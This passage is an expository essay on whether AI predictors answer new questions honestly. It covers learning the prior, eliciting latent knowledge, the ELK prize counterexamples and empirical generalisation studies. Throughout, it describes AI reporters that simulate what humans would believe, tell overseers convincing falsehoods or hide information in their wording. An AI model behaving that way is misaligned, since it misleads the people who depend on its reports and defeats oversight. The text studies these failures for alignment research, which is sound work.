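|---|---|---|---|
| "Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like" | −30 | −200 | −230 |
| "Photographs with a white lower half show huskies" | −60 | −200 | −260 |
| "Huskies are small and have short hair" | −30 | −5,000 | −5,030 |

The data rule out the third text, and people's sense of what a dog breed is rules out the second. Using the first text, people label the husky on grass correctly, and the last network learns to do the same.

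A commenter on Barnes's post gives a forecasting version. In past wars, 50 soldiers beat 5, and 150 beat 15. These records fit the rule that the larger side wins, but they also fit the rules that an even number beats an odd one and that a side wins if it is exactly ten times as large. Only the first rule predicts that 50 soldiers would beat 10. People would choose it because the other two are absurd.

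The no-free-lunch theorems imply that the basis for choosing one extrapolation over another has to come from outside D. "Learning the prior" takes it from people's judgment of which explanations are plausible.

The design guarantees that the network will answer much as a person with Z\* would. If the network gives a wrong answer, either the person would have been wrong too, or the network's answer differs from the person's. If people with Z\* would get 15% of the new questions wrong and the network disagrees with them on 3%, the network gets at most 18% wrong. A random sample of human answers is enough to measure the 3%, but measuring the 15% requires knowing the outcomes. The arithmetic for rare failures also applies unchanged to the network that imitates people.

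### Objections to learning the prior

Richard Ngo, commenting on Barnes's post, doubts that people can judge plausibility well enough. He argues that they are bad at it even for simple statements, and that Z would combine many claims that may interact in complicated ways. Barnes replies that there is no better prior than the judgment of people with good AI assistance. Such people could use the network's own preferences if they trusted them more than their own. They would also only have to judge whether a change makes a text more or less plausible, which is easier than giving the text a probability.

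Ngo also asks how the proposal differs from training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answers that nothing would force such an explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. Learning the prior gives the explanation, Z, a high score only if people who rely on it predict D well.

The size of Z is a harder problem. Writing down everything an image-recognition network has learned would take an enormous text, and a computer can't search among possible texts of that length nearly as efficiently as it can adjust a network's weights. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubts, for example, that anyone could write usable instructions for predicting how proteins fold.

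One alternative is to let Z be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People would judge whether the notes make sense given the structure of the network. If a neuron labelled "detects huskies" responded only to the snow detector, and not to the detectors for ears, tail and coat, they would find the note implausible. But this only works if people can understand the network well enough to use all the knowledge it contains.

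Christiano originally imagined a Z much larger than the predictor, which another model would produce one piece at a time. He later came to expect Z to be about as large as the predictor's weights. He argues that the weights already compress what the predictor learned from D, and that Z only has to compete with them. He concedes that finding such a Z seems very hard, and that the task may partly restate the original problem.

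Nobody could read a text of that size without help, so people would depend on AI models to find and explain the relevant parts. Christiano suggests two methods. In amplification, a person works with many copies of a model, each handling a small piece of the question. In debate, two models argue for different answers and cite short passages of Z, and a person judges between them.

But if these helpers learn to read Z while answering questions from D, and people then use them on questions from D\*, the helpers also face a distribution shift. They might explain Z faithfully for questions about 2019 and misleadingly for questions about 2028, in which case the objection would apply to them as much as to the original predictor.

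Christiano replies that the engineers should never train a helper on D and then use it on D\*. They can train one helper on both sets together, or a separate one for each. Either way, a helper answers only questions like those it was trained on.

If another model generates Z piece by piece, some pieces might also come up only in answers to new questions. Christiano thinks that judging Z's plausibility would prevent this, because a model arguing against Z has a reason to look up any unnecessary piece and use it as evidence that Z is too complicated. Every piece should therefore come up somewhere in training.

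These replies remove the shift in the helpers' questions. But the people who train the helpers must still judge arguments about 2028 without knowing what will happen, so the replies work only if debate or amplification leads people to good judgments.

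## Questions that nobody can check

Random selection doesn't help with questions that nobody can check. The department's lottery might pick one such as "Would unemployment in 2030 have been lower without the tax reform?"

The engineers can then either leave the question out of the training set or ask an economist for her best judgment and train on that. If they leave it out, D will contain only questions that people can answer, and "Could a person check this?" will be a perfect question classifier, because the engineers used the same test to build D. If they train on the economist's judgment, the lottery works as designed, but it trains the predictor to say what an economist would say, whether or not she is right.

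Better instruments and better explanations will make some of these questions checkable, but not the one about the tax reform. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable latent if the person asking about it can't observe it directly. Their example is Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the calculation until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and found the calculation was off by one degree. People can also have all the data and still be unable to interpret it, as with the raw output of a drone's laser scanner.

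### Two policies that agree on D

Christiano describes an AI system that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner would like it to say so when asked. The engineers train it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will answer harder ones the same way.

Two policies fit that training set equally well, because the people who labelled it were right. One is honest answering, where the system puts its own model of the world into words, and the other is human simulation, where it gives the answer a person would give. The policies disagree when a person would be wrong, for example because somebody is blackmailing an executive and has hidden it well.

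*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's locks, sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part of the system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may keep the diamond safe while another lets a robber swap it for a fake or feed a false picture to the camera, and the video looks the same in both cases.

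To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened.

Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds the diamond's coordinates and works out which place contains them. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Both get every easy case right. When a fake is on the pedestal, the honest reporter answers "no" and the human simulator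 answers "yes".

A human simulator applies the same rule to new and familiar questions, so neither a random test set nor changed dates on old questions would reveal it. It would give the department whatever answer to the tax question its economists find convincing, even if the predictor's model of the economy implied the opposite.

### Reasons to expect honesty, and reasons to expect simulation

Honest answering looks like the easier policy to learn. The predictor already represents what is happening, so an honest reporter only has to look up the relevant part and put it into words. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think and run it on the video.

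But this advantage disappears if the reporter can reuse a model of people that the predictor already needs, for example to forecast elections. Honest answering also becomes harder the less the predictor represents the world as people do. If it has no concept for "tree" or "unemployed", the reporter has to learn a complicated translation, and it may be simpler to generate the video and predict what a person would conclude from it.

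Errors in the labels also favour human simulation, and even a low error rate can outweigh a head start for honest answering. Suppose the honest reporter's description is initially 9,000 bits shorter than the human simulator's. Suppose also that the honest reporter gives each mistaken label a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the human simulator predicts it almost with certainty. Each mistake then adds about ten bits to the honest reporter's total, so about 900 mistakes cancel its advantage. In a training set of a million answers, that is an error rate of 0.09%. Adding more data with the same error rate favours the human simulator further, because it adds more mistakes.

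Christiano thinks engineers could limit the damage. If a person overlooks a chair behind a table, the wrong label does no harm as long as the predictor hasn't detected the chair either. The harmful errors are those the predictor could recognise. He suggests comparing pairs of answers, and training on a comparison only when people are confident that one answer is clearly worse. The system could also help people find their mistakes.

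Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers' feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. When asked about sunshine, the AI might honestly give its best guess, or it might give the answer that the developers' evaluation would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce the honest version, even if all of the feedback is correct. They say the result also covers systems that aren't agents, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI.

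The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely the engineers are to get a human simulator. They can still look at how the system computes its answers.

### Making honest answering pay for itself

In the simplicity argument's invented figures, honest answering took 9,000 bits more than human simulation because it had to specify what words mean. Christiano proposed a way to recover those bits. The system would have two outputs, one for honest answers and one for simulated human answers. Training would first settle both outputs and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. It would then fill in the rest, including the model of people, on the condition that the two outputs agree on D.

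Most possible models of people would use words wrongly and so fail this condition. Specifying an honest output therefore supplies much of the information needed to specify the model of people, so that model takes fewer additional bits. Christiano estimates that the total is about the same as for human simulation alone. At best, the method produces a tie between the two, and something else would have to break it.

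*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay that came out of joint work with Christiano, describes several ways for the method to fail. One is that a human simulator can use the condition too, by checking that its world model predicts one half of each input in D from the other half instead of checking that two outputs agree. Few world models pass this check, so it reduces the information needed to specify most of the simulator's world model. An honest system could apply both checks. But if the inputs contain a lot of human language, the two checks supply some of the same information, and their combined reduction no longer offsets the information needed to specify honest answering.

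The essay's first repair is to require agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer contains any information about D. The condition then has to make an exception for questions that people couldn't understand, which creates a problem the essay calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the modelled people understand nothing, every question is an exception and the condition holds automatically. The proposal saves bits only when few models of people satisfy the condition, and now a very simple model does. The essay's author considers this basically fatal to the repaired version.

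A milder variant models people who never get into situations where their answers would be hard to predict. For example, they might never choose to live for a million years. Such a model can fit all the data, since nobody in D has made that choice.

### Better judges

A human simulator succeeds in training because every label is the one a person watching the video would give. The engineers could add cases where that person would be wrong but someone else knows the truth.

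Suppose the vault's camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could find if they searched. A trusted person operating the vault happens to think of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while an honest one gets it right.

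However, a reporter could also get the case right by simulating an unusually thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors no human knows about, even if the predictor had learned to exploit that property.

The engineers could give the judges AI assistants that might help them discover the property. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and competent. Their counterexample is that acquiring knowledge can take less compute by training a network than by doing science. Training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute than training one that only predicts the fold. For any given amount of compute, the predictor may therefore contain information that the assisted judges lack, and a reporter could simulate the assisted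 judges.

Learning the prior aims to close this gap by searching directly for the knowledge that helps people make the best predictions. But the best model of the vault may not contain anything people would recognise as a diamond. They could use it to predict the camera's next picture and still not know whether the diamond was there.

Christiano hoped that a better judging process would at least be harder to simulate. His simple process asks one person who was present, while his complex process uses camera footage, many witnesses and AI assistants. D contains mostly cases where both processes are right, plus some where the complex process reveals an error in the simple one. These latter cases rule out a reporter that simulates the simple process. A reporter that simulates the complex process would have to model assistants about as large as itself. That might take more bits than honest answering,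 after subtracting the bits that honest answering saves elsewhere. He calls the assumptions behind this calculation somewhat heroic.

Another idea is to train on a series of judges, each more careful than the last, and extrapolate to a perfect one. Several people suggested this in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for solutions. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter trained on judges 1 to 10 might learn to simulate judge 15, who is better than any it was trained on but can still be fooled. The engineers could mark each label with the judge's number and ask for judge 1,000. The reporter might then predict what kind of data would carry that number, and if no such judge took part, the most likely explanation for the number could be a clerical error.

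*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a model on several levels of oversight, then uses what the model has learned about an "ideal" evaluator. The ideal evaluator supplies no labels, so the numbered judges are a counterexample here too. They show that the extrapolation could go wrong, but not that it will in current models.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

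The two policies can give identical answers on all of D, so the engineers might instead penalise features of the calculation that they expect only a human simulator to have. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a penalty depends on more than behaviour.

The simplest penalty is on complexity, but it may stop favoring an honest reporter as the predictor grows. A human simulator needs a whole model of human thought, whose size is fixed. An honest reporter needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a very long entry.

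A penalty on computing time is more promising because an honest reporter can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas a human simulator has to reason afresh from the video. In the counterexample, the human reasoning needed for D is fairly easy, but the predictor is so large that just reading its conclusions takes a long time. Christiano and colleagues think a cleverly chosen training set might avoid this, but they leave the question open.

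The engineers could also check where in the predictor's calculation the reporter gets its information. The predictor generates the video last, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspicious. An honest reporter could answer "no" as soon as the predictor has calculated that the robber takes the diamond. The engineers could therefore reward reporters that need only the early stages of the calculation.

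But sometimes what people will believe is settled before what is true. Suppose a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once he controls the camera, nobody will see a theft. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is safe can then answer "yes" sooner than an honest reporter, but it will miss any later theft.

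The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It gave its main prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had published. It then presented new counterexamples to the main families of ideas.

One proposal relies on honest answers changing smoothly. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. If the screen takes a quarter of a second or longer to go up, a viewer would notice it. Above some speed, it goes up between two frames and the viewer misses it. An honest reporter gives nearly the same description just above and just below that speed, but a human simulator jumps from "stolen" to "safe". The engineers could penalise such jumps between similar states of the predictor. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse what it says about the world,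 so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

A second proposal rewards answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain information about that state, while simulated ones seem not to. However, a human simulator could hide the information in its choice of words. If the engineers standardise the wording, it could encode the information in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

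Others proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors and adjusting the reporter slightly at each step. If the first reporter is honest, keeping it honest should take a smaller change than turning it into a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center answers that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of representing the world. An honest reporter would then need a new way to translate the predictor's representations, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new representations only. The resulting reporter would be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

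These counterexamples describe possible systems, and nobody has claimed that they are typical. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works no matter what training produces, so they reject a proposal if it has a single plausible failure. An engineer with a particular system might reasonably use several of the penalties together, since each makes human simulation harder in some cases. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a method meeting the stricter standard exists.

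### What a safe extrapolator would imply

Some readers of the report approached the problem from the other end. They assumed that someone had found an automatic method for turning a predictor and a set of easy, correctly labelled cases into a reliable reporter, and they looked for absurd consequences. They called this automated ontology identification, because the method has to find human concepts within the predictor's own way of representing the world. It must meet two requirements:

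- **Safety:** the reporter never answers YES when the truth is NO. It may answer NO when the truth is YES.
- **Generalisation:** the reporter answers YES to at least one case outside the easy set.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A reporter that always answers NO is safe, and one that answers at random will say YES to something new. Together they are powerful, because any new YES must be correct, so the engineers can add it to the labelled cases and repeat the process.

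Suppose there are five plans for the vault. The diamond is safe under plans 1, 3 and 4, and stolen under plans 2 and 5. At the start, people can judge only plans 1 and 2.

| Round | Labelled cases | What the new reporter adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 is YES, 2 is NO | YES for plan 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 are YES, 2 is NO | YES for plan 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 4 are YES, 2 is NO | Nothing |

In the first round, the reporter has to answer YES to plan 3, 4 or 5, and the safety requirement rules out 5. Suppose it picks 3. In the second round, only plan 4 is left. In the third round, the reporter can't add another YES without breaking the safety requirement, so the engineers know that plan 5 is a NO. They now have correct answers to all five cases from two labels.

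The argument also assumes that, as long as any YES remains undiscovered, the engineers can keep finding predictors whose calculations contain what the next reporter needs. They might have to train these predictors on different sensors or tasks. Under that assumption, the process can stop only at a perfect oracle for the question. Reaching one might take longer than the age of the universe, and the argument doesn't prove that an endless series of small improvements would ever produce one.

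The people who made the argument find this conclusion hard to believe, because how a concept extends to new situations depends on what people want it for. In their example, a paragliding event sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. When a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence, the organisers decided where to put him according to their goals. A reporter that extends "safe" or "healthy" to every possible case would also need to know people's goals, yet its training answers contained only plain facts. The same people looked for a formal proof that no such method can exist and didn't find one.

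### Replies to the argument

Several commenters replied that a reporter doesn't have to settle every case. If a machine takes the diamond apart atom by atom and rebuilds it, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the planner can choose another plan. One commenter noted that the argument had started by excluding questions without objective answers. A reporter that gets all the remaining questions right doesn't need to determine what people would want "diamond" to mean in a strange situation.

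A related reply is that the process could stop early. The training cases may have a natural closure, a larger set of cases that clearly follow from them, and the reporter could refuse to go beyond that set.

The proponents responded that a reporter would need to understand people's goals to know which changes to ignore. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image. All its organs work, but it will starve because its mirrored body can't digest any food on Earth. A reporter that has learned to ignore harmless changes, such as moving or turning the dog, might ignore this one too and report that the dog is healthy. The same geometric change is harmless to a diamond, so a reporter could distinguish the two cases only by understanding why people care about dogs and diamonds.

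The commenter who had suggested the closure agreed that the mirrored dog was a hard case but still expected that some extensions would be clearly safe, such as the logical consequences of the training answers. This seems right, and it avoids the paradox by no longer requiring the reporter to generalise beyond the closure. But the reporter may then refuse the questions people wanted it to answer, such as the tax question, which does not follow logically from any list of recorded outcomes.

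Other commenters objected to the safety requirement because no real method is right every time and small risks add up. If each new YES is 99% certain, the chance that 100 of them are all correct is about 37%. The proponents suggested training several reporters on different sensors and accepting a YES only when all of them agree. But this helps only if the reporters make different mistakes, and a commenter argued that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent.

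The most direct reply is that repetition can't create information. One commenter suggested comparing two possible worlds with the same labels. In the example, plan 3 might be the only remaining plan whose correct answer is YES in one world, and plan 4 the only one in the other. A method that receives the same labels and the same predictor in both worlds must return the same reporter. If that reporter answers YES to plan 3, it is unsafe in the second world, and if it answers YES to plan 4, it is unsafe in the first. If it answers YES to neither, it fails to generalise.

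The proponents objected that this reasoning would also show that ordinary machine learning is impossible. But ordinary learning tolerates some errors, and it works because engineers have reason to think one world is much more likely than the other. A method that must never give a false YES has to exclude the second world completely. The information needed to exclude it can't come from D, for the same reason that D doesn't determine its own extrapolation.

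A last suggestion was to let the reporter become less confident as it moves away from the easy set, instead of treating each new YES as if a person had supplied it. The proponents agreed that this would remove the paradox. The department could then get an answer to its tax question such as "70% likely", but nobody could score that probability against the outcome.

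## How answers change outside the training questions

Nobody can score an oracle on the tax question, but researchers can imitate the situation with questions that have known answers. They train a model on one kind of question, then grade it on another kind whose answers they withheld during training. These experiments test two premises of the objection: that training doesn't disfavour a switching rule, and that the answers to new questions are worse.

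A lower score on new questions can come from a failure to extrapolate, a misleading uniform rule or a switch. The baseline, the score researchers compare the result with, mostly determines which of these an experiment can rule out.

### An experiment with French sentences

In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to test whether honesty generalises. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Researchers train it to answer English questions about French sentences, such as whether a phrase is grammatical, what a word means, or whether the author seems angry or sad. They pretend that people, using textbooks and dictionaries, can judge only the answers about grammar and meaning, so the training set contains no labelled answers about tone.

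The model must have learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. The experiment tests whether the model also reports this information when asked.

Bilingual speakers can then grade the answers about tone. Because these speakers took no part in the training, the model is in much the same position as an oracle whose overseers can't judge its answers, but the experimenters can still find out which answers are correct. In effect, they use questions that experts can check as a stand-in for questions that nobody can.

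Questions about tone may simply be harder than questions about grammar. Christiano therefore suggests comparing the model with a second one that did train on labelled answers about tone. If the second model does much better, the first model's errors probably don't come from a lack of ability, though the labels may also have taught the second model something new.

He wanted only three to five categories of question, although machine learning usually works better with a thousand. With a thousand, one more category would be close to a random draw from a familiar pool, but the questions people care about rise in difficulty in a few large steps. People can answer some quickly and others only with careful thought. On harder ones, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and they never answer the hardest correctly.

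Christiano guessed that the plain version of the experiment would fail, so he proposed an addition. If a model is asked whether the author is angry or sad and replies "*en colère* means 'angry'", people who know no French can still reject the answer because it has nothing to do with tone. If training penalises such answers, the model must either answer truthfully or give a convincing false answer. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A commenter was more than 80% confident of a negative result, and expected the extra training to make the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct.

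French may also be too easy a test. Internet text contains many honest answers about French sentences and few skilful bluffs, so pretraining already favours honesty there. Christiano suggested testing a system that plays a computer game it has never read about instead.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers could also split questions by reading level, labeling answers about simple sentences and testing the model on difficult ones. This split matters for any oracle because people label easy questions more reliably, so D will tend to contain easier questions than the ones people want to ask.

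In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used four collections of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They ranked the questions by human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Then they gave a model only easy examples and tested it on hard questions.

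Their two baselines were the same model with no examples and the same model with hard examples. They calculated how much of the gap between these baselines the easy examples closed:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

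For Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, the share of the gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the labels contained mistakes. In one test, hard examples were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, and the easy ones gave better results once 10% of their labels were wrong.

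In the main experiments, the model saw at most ten examples, far too few to teach it college physics. Hase and colleagues therefore think that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The baseline with hard examples suits this kind of test because it allows for questions that the model can't answer with either kind of help. A low share would suggest either a rule that works only on easy questions or a switch, but it wouldn't show which. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the test questions and their answers had appeared in the pretraining text.

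Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got less favourable results with a different measure of difficulty. They collected the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions. They then used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question, β, and the ability of each model, θ, together:

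Probability(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before this training. The gains were largest for groups next to the training group and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. When the difference was large enough, accuracy fell below its level before this training. This happened whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions. On one set of reasoning problems,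 for example, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. The pattern was broadly similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

An earlier benchmark, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), suggests that larger models may also benefit less from easy training questions as problems get harder, at least for models like GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics. For small models trained on chess puzzles, the gains extended further into harder problems.

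The two main studies disagree partly because people and language models find different questions hard. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and their own measure of difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between their measure and the length of the answer on one set of mathematics problems. Questions that are hard for people can therefore include many that are easy for a model. College physics may have been a smaller step for Llama-2 than it is for a student.

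People have to label the questions in D, so which questions go into it depends on how hard they are for people. But how well the oracle answers questions outside D seems to depend on how hard they are for the oracle. The department can measure that difficulty for forecasts once the outcomes are known, but not for the tax question, because it would need to know which models had answered correctly.

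The results also differ in how much they reveal about causes. If a trained model does worse than the untrained one, it can't have lacked the ability from the start. Either it learned a rule that suits only one level of difficulty, or the training damaged abilities it had before. A smaller gain is harder to interpret because Kordi and colleagues left out the scores for models trained and tested on the same group, which would show how much there was to gain.

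### Labels from a weaker supervisor

All these studies gave the models mostly correct labels. If the department asks economists to label questions like the one about the tax reform, some of the labels will be wrong, and nobody will know which.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the economist. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. The result is again a share of a gap, with the small model's accuracy at 0% and the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers at 100%.

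When a weaker model supervises a large one, the result can be scored as the share of the accuracy gap that the large model closes between its supervisor and a copy of itself trained on correct answers. A large model that learned to answer exactly as its supervisor would should score 0%. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. But results were poor on predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to the training of chatbots.

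The training and test questions came from the same pool, so this experiment can't detect whether a model answers familiar and new questions differently. It tests whether the model learned one uniform rule, imitating the supervisor. In the most favourable cases, the large model mostly didn't learn that rule, even though imitation fits the labels better than the truth does.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons not to expect the same from a superhuman model with human supervisors. First, such a model will probably have a detailed representation of how people think, whereas GPT-4 may not have had an existing representation of a small model's mistakes. Imitating its supervisors may therefore be much easier for the superhuman model to learn. Second, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for questions beyond human ability.

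*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder task for the supervisor, a small model that learns from one kind of data and then labels another. An economist who knows 2016 to 2025 would face a similar task in labelling questions about 2028. The table gives image recognition accuracies in percent.

| Images to label | Small supervisor | Large model, supervisor's labels | Large model, correct labels |
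|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (no shift) | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, from new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, from a new period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The large model recovered about three fifths of the gap when there was no shift, but almost none of it when there was. With the shift, it did slightly worse than its supervisor on the satellite images. In a separate test with 19 kinds of distorted photographs, it did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

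The results were milder for text. The large model beat its supervisor in all five comparisons with a shift, but often only by a little. When the supervisor had to label product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, the share recovered fell from 31% to 11% for one pair of models and from 53% to 30% for another. This happened even though the large models had more training examples in the tests with a shift.

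The cause is easy to identify here because the large model was trained and tested on the same kind of data, so nothing in the test would make it switch rules. The supervisor failed to extrapolate, and the large model was trained on the supervisor's mistakes.

Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by using several supervisors. They first trained the large model only on examples where all the supervisors agreed, then let training adjust how much weight each supervisor's labels received. The best supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the large model was never given the correct labels. With three supervisors, accuracy on the wildlife images rose from 46.8% to 52.8%. This is still far below the 94.8% the model could reach with correct labels, so either the supervisors shared most of their mistakes or the method couldn't find the right labels among the wrong ones.

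### Models that can answer correctly but follow another rule

The clearest evidence of a misleading uniform rule comes from an older study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023). It uses 69 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair for training and the other for testing. In every task, a model sees an instruction and two responses, and picks the response that follows the instruction better. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

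To measure the model's ability, they tuned copies of it on up to 650 examples of the test task, or of a cleaned-up version of that task, and took the best accuracy. They then calculated the accuracy after training on the other task as a percentage of this best accuracy. For example, after training on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, which was 87% of its best.

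This suggests that the model had learned to recognise which response follows the instruction. But in other pairs of tasks, that rule and a competing one favour different responses. In a simplified version of one task, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks, without capital letters, and mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. They also tended to choose correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, and chose answers that reflected common human misconceptions.

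Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with a simpler rule: pick the response that the original language model predicts better. Across the test tasks, the trained model agreed with this rule 70% of the time but was right only 66% of the time. They suggest that training made the model attend to qualities common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak.

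A lack of ability can't explain most of these errors, since a little training on the test tasks usually removed them. The model may have recognized the new questions and answered them differently, but a single rule applied to every question could also produce such errors. For example, the rule "pick the response that sounds like a typical helpful person" works on ordinary instructions and fails when the instruction asks for something unusual.

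Better methods helped only a little. On the 15 pairs that the researchers selected as especially difficult, the best method raised the average score by 12 percentage points over an untrained baseline, out of a possible 48. Standard fine-tuning raised it by 4. Even with the best method, the model was close to guessing, or worse, on six of the 15. Larger models did better on test tasks that were merely unlike the training task, but not on those designed to expose a wrong rule. (All of the models were from 2023 and had at most 30 billion parameters.)

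Standard fine-tuning had the highest accuracy (94%) when the training and test tasks were the same, but this high score on familiar questions did not mean it was the best method.

Two models with the same score can still differ on new questions. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the same photographs, by the same method, and varied only the random numbers that training uses. The networks were about equally accurate on photographs withheld at random, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted photographs. The same thing happened with networks that assess retinal scans when the scans came from a type of camera missing from the training set.

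The experiment compares each network with the others in its group. All of them had the same data and design, so neither can explain why one did better than another. Each network ended up with one of several possible rules by chance. The scores don't show whether a network that did badly followed one poor rule throughout or switched between two.

The department can use the same idea without any correct answers. It trains two predictors that differ only in their random numbers and compares their answers to the questions in D\*. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the questions, their average error must be at least 10%. This works even for questions like the tax question. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because both predictors may have learned to answer as an economist would.

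### Looking for the answer inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models that switch rules, whereas none of the experiments above started with a model known to do so. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In one set, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

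The researchers then tried to recover the correct answer from the activations on Bob's questions. They trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe could learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to answer. These often differ on Bob's questions but are the same on Alice's, so either would fit the training data.

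The best probe reached an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 92% of the gap on questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but 40% on questions from science exams.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. They could apply this rule without knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

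They could also detect the switch without any examples of wrong answers. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on other questions were from this pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of up to 0.95. Unlike the test with changed dates, this method doesn't require engineers to guess the cue.

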